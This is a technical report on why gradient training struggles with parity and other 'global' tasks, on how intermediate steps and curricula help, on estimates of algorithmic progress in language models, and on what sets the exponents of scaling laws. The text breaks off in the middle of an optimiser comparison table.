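At 30 bits, the variance is at most about a billionth of G². Its square root, the typical shift in the gradient from one subset to another, is about G/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with sampling noise of roughly G/√B, so a batch would need around a billion examples to distinguish the shift from this noise. At 100 bits, the shift is about 10^(−15) of G, close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. The calculation makes no assumption about the architecture. A deeper or wider network may change G, but it does not change the factor 2^n.

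This is strong evidence about ordinary gradient training, but does not prove that every gradient method fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem concerns the average gradient. The gradient on a single string still depends on that string's label, so the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from a list of such gradients. An earlier version, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), expresses the belief that a carefully constructed starting point would let gradient descent learn random parities in polynomial time. Nobody trains language models from such a starting point, so the obstacle remains in practice.

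Gaussian elimination isn't a general substitute either. It fails when some labels are wrong, and the best known algorithm then takes time 2^O(n/log n), according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026). Gradient training is clearly worse than other methods only when all the labels are correct.

The size of the subset matters too. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) steps to learn the parity of k bits out of n. With 100 bits, that would be about 10,000 steps for a subset of three and ten billion for a subset of six.

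### The globality barrier

Parity is an artificial task, and Abbe and colleagues looked for a measure that would also identify other tasks that gradients can't learn. Their measure, the globality degree, is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must examine together to find any usable correlation with the answer, if it already knows how often each token occurs. The parity of k hidden bits has a globality degree of k (for k up to half of n), because any k − 1 of those bits give no usable information about the answer.

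Abbe and colleagues' main example is a graph of 2n points that form either one loop or two loops of n points each. The model receives the connections in random order and must predict whether two marked points lie on the same loop. Any n − 1 of the connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights on this task, and the training needed rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed for every n of seven or more, even after 100,000 updates on 512 fresh examples each, or about 51 million in total.

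They conjecture that a standard transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task exactly when the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove only one direction of this, for a variant of the loop task and under technical assumptions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still calls the general claim a conjecture.

The barrier also applies to chain of thought. Abbe and colleagues prove that the same loop variant remains unlearnable when the model writes intermediate steps without guidance on what they should contain. More steps can therefore expand what a transformer can express without expanding what it can learn.

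### Intermediate steps and curricula

The hidden parity becomes easy to learn if the training data include running totals. The first total is the first bit of the subset, the second adds the second bit, and so on. Each total depends on two earlier tokens, the previous total and one new bit, so the globality falls from k to 2. For the loop task, writing out the walk from point to point lowers the globality to 3, and transformers trained on such walks learned the task easily.

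Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors had found the same effect in images. Each example was a set of k small pictures of sloping lines, and the label showed whether the number of upward slopes was even or odd. A network that also received the slope of each picture as a label learned the task in 2,500 updates. A network trained on the final label alone made no progress in 20,000 updates for larger k.

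*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests the distinction between the two limits directly. Small transformers trained to write out their steps computed parity perfectly for strings of 8 to 256 bits, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps. Models that had to answer at once, with only the final answer as a target, reached 66 per cent on 8 bits and 50 per cent on longer strings. When training supplied the running total as a target at every position, models that wrote nothing solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. The architecture could therefore solve the task in one pass, but the final answer alone was too weak a signal for training to find the weights.

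Recent theory supports this. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps, then learn to give the answer directly as training removes those steps one by one. The proof uses an activation function that already outputs 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so the network has to learn which bits count but not how to compute parity. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a deeper network, with log₂ k layers for a subset of k bits and one stage of training per layer, so a subset of 64 bits takes six stages. In its setting, if the subset grows in proportion to n and there is no intermediate supervision, no method limited to a polynomial number of examples and approximate gradients does better than chance.

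A curriculum, meaning an ordering or mixture of easy and hard examples, can have the same effect when nobody supplies the steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. The model is given two separate chains of n points and a starting point, and has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. A transformer can't solve this task in one pass, because the problem of tracking swaps of five objects can be translated into it, but a one-layer transformer can solve it by writing one point after another.

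If a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns to walk step by step in training time proportional to n². If every example starts far away, the model's behaviour barely changes until the training time is exponential in n. The reason is similar to the one for parity. A model with only a slight preference for stepping forward will almost certainly jump somewhere at random on a long walk, and after that its answer is right half the time. Strengthening that preference slightly adds almost no reward, so the gradient is nearly flat. On short walks, strengthening the preference does increase the reward, and the step-by-step behaviour learned there carries over to long walks.

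Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations of varying difficulty, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained without any problems of the target difficulty did far better than the model trained only on those problems. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, because the loss had already levelled off. The experiment covered only one kind of problem and used a small model, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that the effect isn't confined to toy networks.

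A model that learns to solve problems step by step may still fail on problems that need more steps than its training examples did. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model on loop problems with walks of 6 steps and tested it on walks of 12, it failed. They then made each step depend only on the question and the latest state, and models with this format handled the longer walks. On parity, models trained on at most 30 bits generalised to between 50 and 55, and on addition they went from 10 digits to 18. The designers had built in the assumption that the same operation repeats, and the models generalised further because that assumption was true for these problems.

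### From worst cases to ordinary tasks

The theorems about TC⁰ concern exact answers on every input, as input length grows without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may easily solve the same problems up to some input length, which can be quite large. If each round of combining swaps took two layers, the 36-layer K2-Horizon model could fit 18 rounds, enough for 262,144 swaps, but training might not find the weights to do this. Current models can also write out their reasoning, and a model that can run code can use an ordinary program to do the swaps. For such systems, the one-pass limit mostly determines how many steps an answer takes.

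The worst cases for gradient training are also unusual. In a random parity problem, knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no clue to the label, whereas most real tasks offer partial clues. Human text also contains much worked arithmetic, proofs and explained code, which provide the kind of intermediate supervision that makes hard tasks learnable. We can therefore infer little about a model pretrained on such text from a theorem about networks trained from scratch on final answers.

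Partial clues can also lead a network to learn shortcuts, however. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether two points were connected in random graphs with 24 points and 24 connections, and it passed 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 updates. A benchmark score would not have shown how it did this, but their further tests indicated that it was relying on shortcuts, such as how many connections a point has, and had not learned to follow paths.

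It is also unclear how much greater expressive power helps on everyday tasks. The 7-billion-weight hybrid model in the *Olmo Hybrid* paper closely resembles an existing transformer, Olmo 3, and matched its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. But the theory used code as its example, and after pretraining the hybrid was worse at code, scoring 17.1 against 19.6. Further training on selected data put it slightly ahead, at 32.9 against 32.1. Merrill and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious why the ability to solve particular formal problems should improve scores on unrelated benchmarks, and they offer a separate theory to explain this. The hybrid's advantage looks real, but its code scores give little support to the idea that the advantage comes from tracking variables.

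## How much past progress came from better algorithms

The Olmo hybrid needed fewer training tokens than a transformer to reach the same score on one test. Researchers who compare algorithms from different years usually express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, with compute measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The best-known estimate for language models is a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain came from two changes that became more valuable as developers used more compute, and that better training data may have contributed more than better model design since 2019.

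### Measuring the gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old one on C operations.

If both algorithms have the same scaling exponent, the gain is the same at every compute budget. With an exponent of 0.10, for example, cutting the coefficient by 10 per cent is equivalent to using 2.9 times the compute, because (1/0.9)^(1/0.10) = 2.9. If the new algorithm has a larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so a single figure is correct for only one budget. If the old algorithm levels off before it reaches the target, no amount of compute would be enough for it to get there, so the gain is undefined.

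The most direct way to estimate f is to train both algorithms. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition with popular open-source models, and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019. Retraining a decade of language models at full size would be very expensive, so most estimates for language rely on developers' published results.

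### An estimate from 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, drawn from Wikipedia and a collection called the Penn Treebank. For each of 231 models they had the loss, the publication date, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. They then fitted scaling laws in which weights and data both become more effective every year:

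loss = A/(N · e^(gY))^α + B/(D · e^(hY))^β

Here Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates of progress. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For instance, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. The first version of the paper gave a much narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, despite using a higher confidence level.

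From 2014 to 2023, this rate would amount to a roughly 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so even on this estimate it contributed more than algorithms did. A second calculation averages each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By this calculation, scaling accounts for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

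Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Their method can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it doesn't account for the possibility that an innovation helps more at one scale than at another.

They also estimated how much the transformer helped. In their fit, it lowers reducible loss by only 5.4 per cent, but achieving the same reduction without it would take 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The factor is this large because loss falls very slowly with scale in their data, so it would be an overestimate if the fitted scaling exponents are too small.

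### Why the estimates vary so much

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains why the exponents could be wrong. The method assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms in a given year. If labs with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit counts some of the benefit of their algorithms as a benefit of data, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If labs with better algorithms use less data because they are already ahead, β comes out too low and the rate of progress too high.

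To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation between a lab's hidden quality and the logarithm of its dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

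The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. If the whole difference were bias, they would have overstated progress about ninefold, and compute requirements would have halved every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill describes this calculation as very much a first pass. The correction is probably too large, because the preferred fit in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper has no floor, and leaving out the floor is enough to make the exponent smaller. It also shrinks the fitted effect of time, so the ratio of the two, which determines the rate of progress, may change much less. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor made little practical difference to their halving times.

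However, Whitfill is clearly right that labs differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period the paper covers, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

More recent estimates of the rate have not converged. A review in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, shows estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error ranges. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. Some methods produce absurd results when they rely on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and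 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

The review more sensibly compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that used the same amount of training compute and scored substantially higher on MMLU. This comparison implies that algorithms became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, 2 to 6 times, from a 2024 study.

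The review's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. His guess covers better data and post-training as well as pretraining algorithms, and he admits that it might change from day to day. He also points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

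### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing improvements with ablation experiments. They built a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers in the network before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
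| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule tested | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. The team also trained a "retro" transformer with four older parts at once. Multiplying the gains from the single changes predicts that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7.

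Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts designed at different times don't work well together, much as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. If so, ablations would exaggerate the value of each part. The size of the effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas comparing individual training runs gives 2.7.

The team then added rough estimates from other papers for changes that are hard to test at this size: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, and an estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger than that.

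### Two changes that grew with compute

Changes whose value grows with scale could account for the missing factor. To test this, the team trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They chose learning rates separately for each design. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted the remainder, the reducible loss, as k · C^(−a).

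| Design | Exponent a | Coefficient k |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

At equal loss, the modern transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

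The measured gain was a factor of 7.9 at a total loss of 5.3 and a factor of 29 at a loss of 4.4. At 2017 compute levels, the curves imply a factor of about 77. This is plausible, since Hernandez and Brown found a factor of 61 between a 2014 translation system and a 2017 transformer. Neither the refinements made to transformers after 2017 nor the choice of optimiser changed the exponent much.

The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with the number of weights growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues' formulas give the following for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP,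 their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Rule | Weights | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.43 |

With the Chinchilla rule, a developer could reach the loss of 0.53 with 3.7 times less compute. By the same formulas, the saving is a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules lead to almost the same model, and about 7 at 10^23. Following Kaplan's rule therefore wasted very little compute in small experiments. It is unclear which rule many developers were following before 2022, so 3.7 is the saving for someone who had followed Kaplan's advice exactly.

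Extending all the curves to the 2023 budget gives a total gain of about 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

We calculate the shares with logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes together give a gain of about 1,309 times, and ln(1,309)/ln(3,360) = 0.88, so they account for 88 per cent of the total. A total gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations that nobody tested, or errors in the exponents.

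On this account, the gain is much smaller for anyone with little compute, such as a university group training tiny models. At 10^16 FLOP, new algorithms may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20 over a decade, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law (a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years) would give.

### Two rates of progress for the same models

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm we compare with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same design every year, a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, and increases only the compute. Compute grows 4.1 times a year, as it has for notable models. In the table below, the starting gain of 100 over LSTMs is arbitrary.

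| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 433 | 2 |

The algorithm improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Both numbers are correct, but the developer has invented nothing since year 0. The third column grows only because an LSTM would fall further behind if someone tried to scale it up to match.

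The 2024 estimate assumes that progress depends on the date, so it would count this growth as a series of new improvements. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes this objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought a less than tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He says he is far from an expert, and much of his argument rests on the first version of the Gundlach paper.

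The transformer deserves part of the credit for the gains that came with more compute, because the same extra compute would have helped LSTMs far less. A design with a better scaling exponent gains more from every later increase in compute, so the contributions of design and scale can't be separated completely.

Researchers may also have found designs that work well at large scale because that is where they were looking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, they might develop algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as some academic labs do already. The historical record can't rule this out, since compute grew throughout the period. (This matters for AI systems that would try to improve themselves on a fixed amount of compute.)

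### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, so reaching the 2023 budget means extrapolating the curve across five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain. When the team made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The range includes 22,000 but starts at a figure 45 times smaller, so the rough agreement with Ho and colleagues only weakly confirms either estimate.

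The estimated total has also been unstable across versions of the paper. At 10^23 FLOP, the first version gave a gain of more than 20,000, according to Epoch AI, whereas the exponents in the current version would give only about 7,000.

The LSTM might also do better with more tuning. One small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the standard settings from earlier work, and turning off dropout (a technique that randomly disables some units during training) lowered it to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers. They add that researchers long thought gradient descent without Adam's rescaling was much worse for transformers, until a study with better settings found only a small difference.

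LSTM training carried error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have worsened the LSTM's performance and exaggerated the transformer's advantage. But both designs read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

There is fairly good evidence that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale over the range tested. It is plausible that the advantage kept growing at the same rate up to the scale of real systems, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check. The analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training. One estimate is that the move to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, improved performance about as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute would.

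### Better data or better models

In September 2026, two experimenters tested the effects of data and model design separately. They took openly published model recipes (from GPT-2 to OLMo 2) and public text collections (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

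At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved performance as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it as much as using 3.7 times the compute. These gains multiply to 44, but, as in the ablations, the combined gain was smaller. Changing both at once was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over six years.

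A 12-fold gain from data is much larger than the factor of 3 in the Gundlach paper, probably in part because models score higher on benchmarks when their training text resembles the questions. The Pile, a broad collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse here than the older OpenWebText, although it could be the better choice for a model that has to write code. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text.

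The experimenters think the main contribution of model research was to make large amounts of compute usable, and they warn against concluding that it achieved little. As models and clusters of chips grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Much of the research on architecture and software went into solving these problems. A method that keeps a run of 10^25 FLOP from failing may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the run would have succeeded without it.

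A comparison of training costs is consistent with a large role for data. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent small model called nanochat, which cost $73 to train, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware and 8-fold from data. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

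### Whether data curation is algorithm design

Data curation involves design. People built and tested the automated filters that produced UltraFineWeb, and they can improve such filters through the same trial and error they use to improve an optimiser. If the question is how much human ingenuity reduced the need for compute, it would be arbitrary to leave this work out.

This report asks whether the learning algorithm limits what a system can learn, so data curation should not count here as algorithmic progress. It changes the training recipe but not the learning algorithm. When better training data lets an unchanged algorithm do as well with a twelfth of the compute, the old result did not reflect a limit of the algorithm.

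The distinction is less clear for synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities while using about 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, the model it copied. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of performance, but it does not show that a developer could have reached that level first with so little compute.

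This may help explain why *Secret Sauce* finds its largest savings, up to 8,000-fold, at modest levels of capability that other models had already passed. Gundlach and colleagues find the smallest gains in small training runs, but those runs had no stronger model to learn from.

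## Whether design changes the slope of the scaling curve

A better design can lower the scaling curve, which saves the same factor of compute at every budget, or make it steeper, which saves a factor that grows with the budget.

If the scaling exponent is a, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 to a modern transformer, which means about 1,700 times the compute. Under one recent theory, all current language models have an exponent of 1/6, which means 64 times. If a new optimiser makes training 1.55 times as efficient without changing the exponent of 0.093, the first halving takes about 1,100 times the compute instead of 1,700, but the next still takes about 1,700 times.

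Researchers disagree about what sets the exponent. If it comes from the data, designers may be unable to do much about it.

### Power laws in the data

Liu and Gore (2026) write in *Neural Scaling Universality* that most theories attribute the scaling exponent to the data. In a body of text, a few facts and skills are very common and most are rare. If their frequencies follow a power law and a model learns the common ones first, its loss follows a power law too.

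Suppose the jth most common pattern adds j^(−1.5) to the loss until the model learns it. Once the model has learned the n most common patterns, the remaining loss is roughly 2 · n^(−0.5), so the model has to learn four times as many patterns to halve it. If the jth most common pattern adds j^(−1.1) instead, the model has to learn 1,024 times as many patterns to halve the remaining loss.

These theories differ on whether design affects the exponent. In the "quantization model" of Michaud and colleagues, the exponent depends only on the data. In theories like that of Bahri and colleagues, who studied simple linear models, it can also depend on the architecture, such as the number of layers. *Coupled Scaling* (Jie Wang, 2026) gives a formula for this dependence. If the pattern of rank j adds j^(−b) to the loss, and the number of learned patterns grows as R^ρ with the resource R, then loss falls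 as R^(−ρ(b−1)). The data determine b, but ρ may depend on the learner.

Some direct evidence supports the picture of many small gains. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Pingjie Wang, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a given token tended to fall in one fairly short step, and the distribution of these steps over time reproduced the slope of the overall curve. However, a different learner might take the same steps at different times, so this doesn't show that the data alone determine the exponent.

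One theory uses the statistics of language to derive an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of data. Liu and Gore point out that this matches the early part of real training, but that the loss later falls faster, with an exponent of around 1/3.

### Three mechanisms and an exponent of 1/6

Liu and Gore, physicists at MIT, propose that all current language models have the same scaling exponents. They attribute these exponents to three mechanisms that most changes in data or architecture would leave in place.

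Softmax, the last step of a language model, turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 0.1 and training multiplies all scores by 10, the gap becomes 1 and the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 0.73. If training multiplies them by 100, the gap becomes 10 and the probability is 0.99995. In a toy model where one answer is always correct, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the scores.

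Let β be the scale of the scores. Almost all the remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two candidates are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs shrinks as 1/β. The loss is therefore about c/β for some constant c, and its gradient with respect to β has size c/β². Under gradient descent,

dβ/dt = c/β², so β³ = 3ct and the loss is proportional to t^(−1/3)

The training signal weakens as the model becomes more confident. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Large models usually train on most of their text only once, so the amount of data can serve as a proxy for training time.

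Width matters because a model represents far more features than its layers have dimensions. The features overlap, and the resulting error shrinks in inverse proportion to the width m. The error also shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of layers ℓ, because many layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. If the layers instead approximated a smooth process, this error could fall as ℓ^(−3), but measurements on trained models favour averaging. With D for the number of training tokens, the full formula is

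loss = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + floor

Doubling both the width and the depth increases the number of weights, which is about 12m²ℓ, eightfold. If the data also rise eightfold, compute rises 64-fold and each of the three terms halves. Loss above the floor therefore falls as C^(−1/6).

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three published families of models. They followed the loss during the training of Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. When they let the time exponent vary for four of these models, it fell between 0.31 and 0.37. They acknowledge that the evidence on width and depth is weaker, because they had to estimate two coefficients and a floor from only six models.

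The Chinchilla models cover a wider range of shapes, and they fit all three terms once Liu and Gore exclude those trained on too little data. The original Chinchilla paper reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same models found 0.37. Both are near 1/3, but halving the data term would take 12 times as much data with an exponent of 0.28 and 6.5 times as much with 0.37. In the third family, Farseer, width and depth always grew in proportion, so those models could only test the combined effect of the two. For both Chinchilla and Farseer, the best loss at each compute budget was consistent with an exponent of 1/6.

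In most of these fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor, so a good fit shows that the theory is compatible with the data, but not that slightly different exponents would fit worse. They call their proposal a hypothesis that needs more verification, and expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. They also suggest that data-based theories may be correct early in training, while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. They cite preliminary evidence that other classes of model with better exponents may exist.

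If they are right, most design work changes only the coefficients. They expect this to hold for mixture-of-experts models and transformers that reuse their layers, as long as the three mechanisms still apply.

### The optimiser in toy models

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) argues that the exponent depends on the optimiser. The experiments use random-feature regression, in which a network has one layer of fixed random units and training adjusts only the weights on their outputs. The input data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Ordinary gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the others slowly. The natural gradient corrects for this by rescaling the steps, but requires more computation.

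When the variances in the data fell off roughly as they do in natural language, loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.31 for the natural gradient and 0.12 for gradient descent. Halving the loss would take about 9 times as many units with the natural gradient and about 360 times with gradient descent. A stand-in for Muon, a newer optimiser, also reached 0.31, and a stand-in for AdamW reached 0.16. The differences mostly disappeared when the variances were closer to equal.

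The experiment runs gradient descent for 2,000 steps at every model size but solves the natural-gradient case exactly. Training only the output weights is a least-squares problem, so gradient descent would approach the same solution if it ran long enough. The gap in slope therefore depends on limited training time. Real training is also limited, so the effect could still matter, but Ramani and Jain did not test it on language models. They note that their networks can't learn new features and that their stand-in for Muon leaves out parts of the real method.

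In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) found no such difference when they varied the amount of data. Liu and Gore are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent test of their theory. The team trained a single softmax layer to sort inputs into 128 classes with seven optimisers. With SGD, which is plain gradient descent on batches, loss fell as the number of steps to the power −0.34, but with Adam, no single exponent described the curve. The error from scores being too small fell with an exponent of 0.48, and the error from weights pointing in the wrong direction fell with an exponent of only 0.08.

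When the learning rate was tuned separately for each amount of data, the best achievable loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both SGD and Adam. SGD's best learning rate hardly changed with the amount of data, while Adam's fell, so keeping Adam's learning rate fixed would make its curve look flatter than it is. Muon and the other optimisers also gave exponents consistent with 1/3.

Feature learning may matter more than the optimiser. A network that learns features adjusts its inner layers to the task, as language models do, instead of leaving them random. *Coupled Scaling* and other papers cite theoretical work by Bordelon and colleagues (2025), who found that feature learning improves the exponents for training time and compute on hard targets, meaning those that the network's initial features represent poorly. It made little difference on easier targets.

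### Muon and AdamW in language models

AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, while Muon treats the update to a layer as a matrix and adjusts it to be about equally strong in every direction. Several groups have compared the two on real language models, and none of the results covered here shows a steeper scaling curve for Muon than for AdamW.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports compute exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found exponents of 0.211 for AdamW and about 0.217 for a new family of optimisers at small scale. The paper describes the new optimisers' advantage as a nearly constant shift and calls for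 larger experiments.

Muon's advantage may shrink with scale. Ramani and Jain cite one study in which carefully tuned runs kept a 1.4-fold advantage up to 1.4 billion weights, and another in which the advantage fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion weights. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason. In its experiments, Muon's advantage over Adam stayed constant when models grew only wider but shrank when they also grew deeper.

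In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues tried fitting a separate scaling law to each of five optimisers, using language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights.

| Optimiser | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 |
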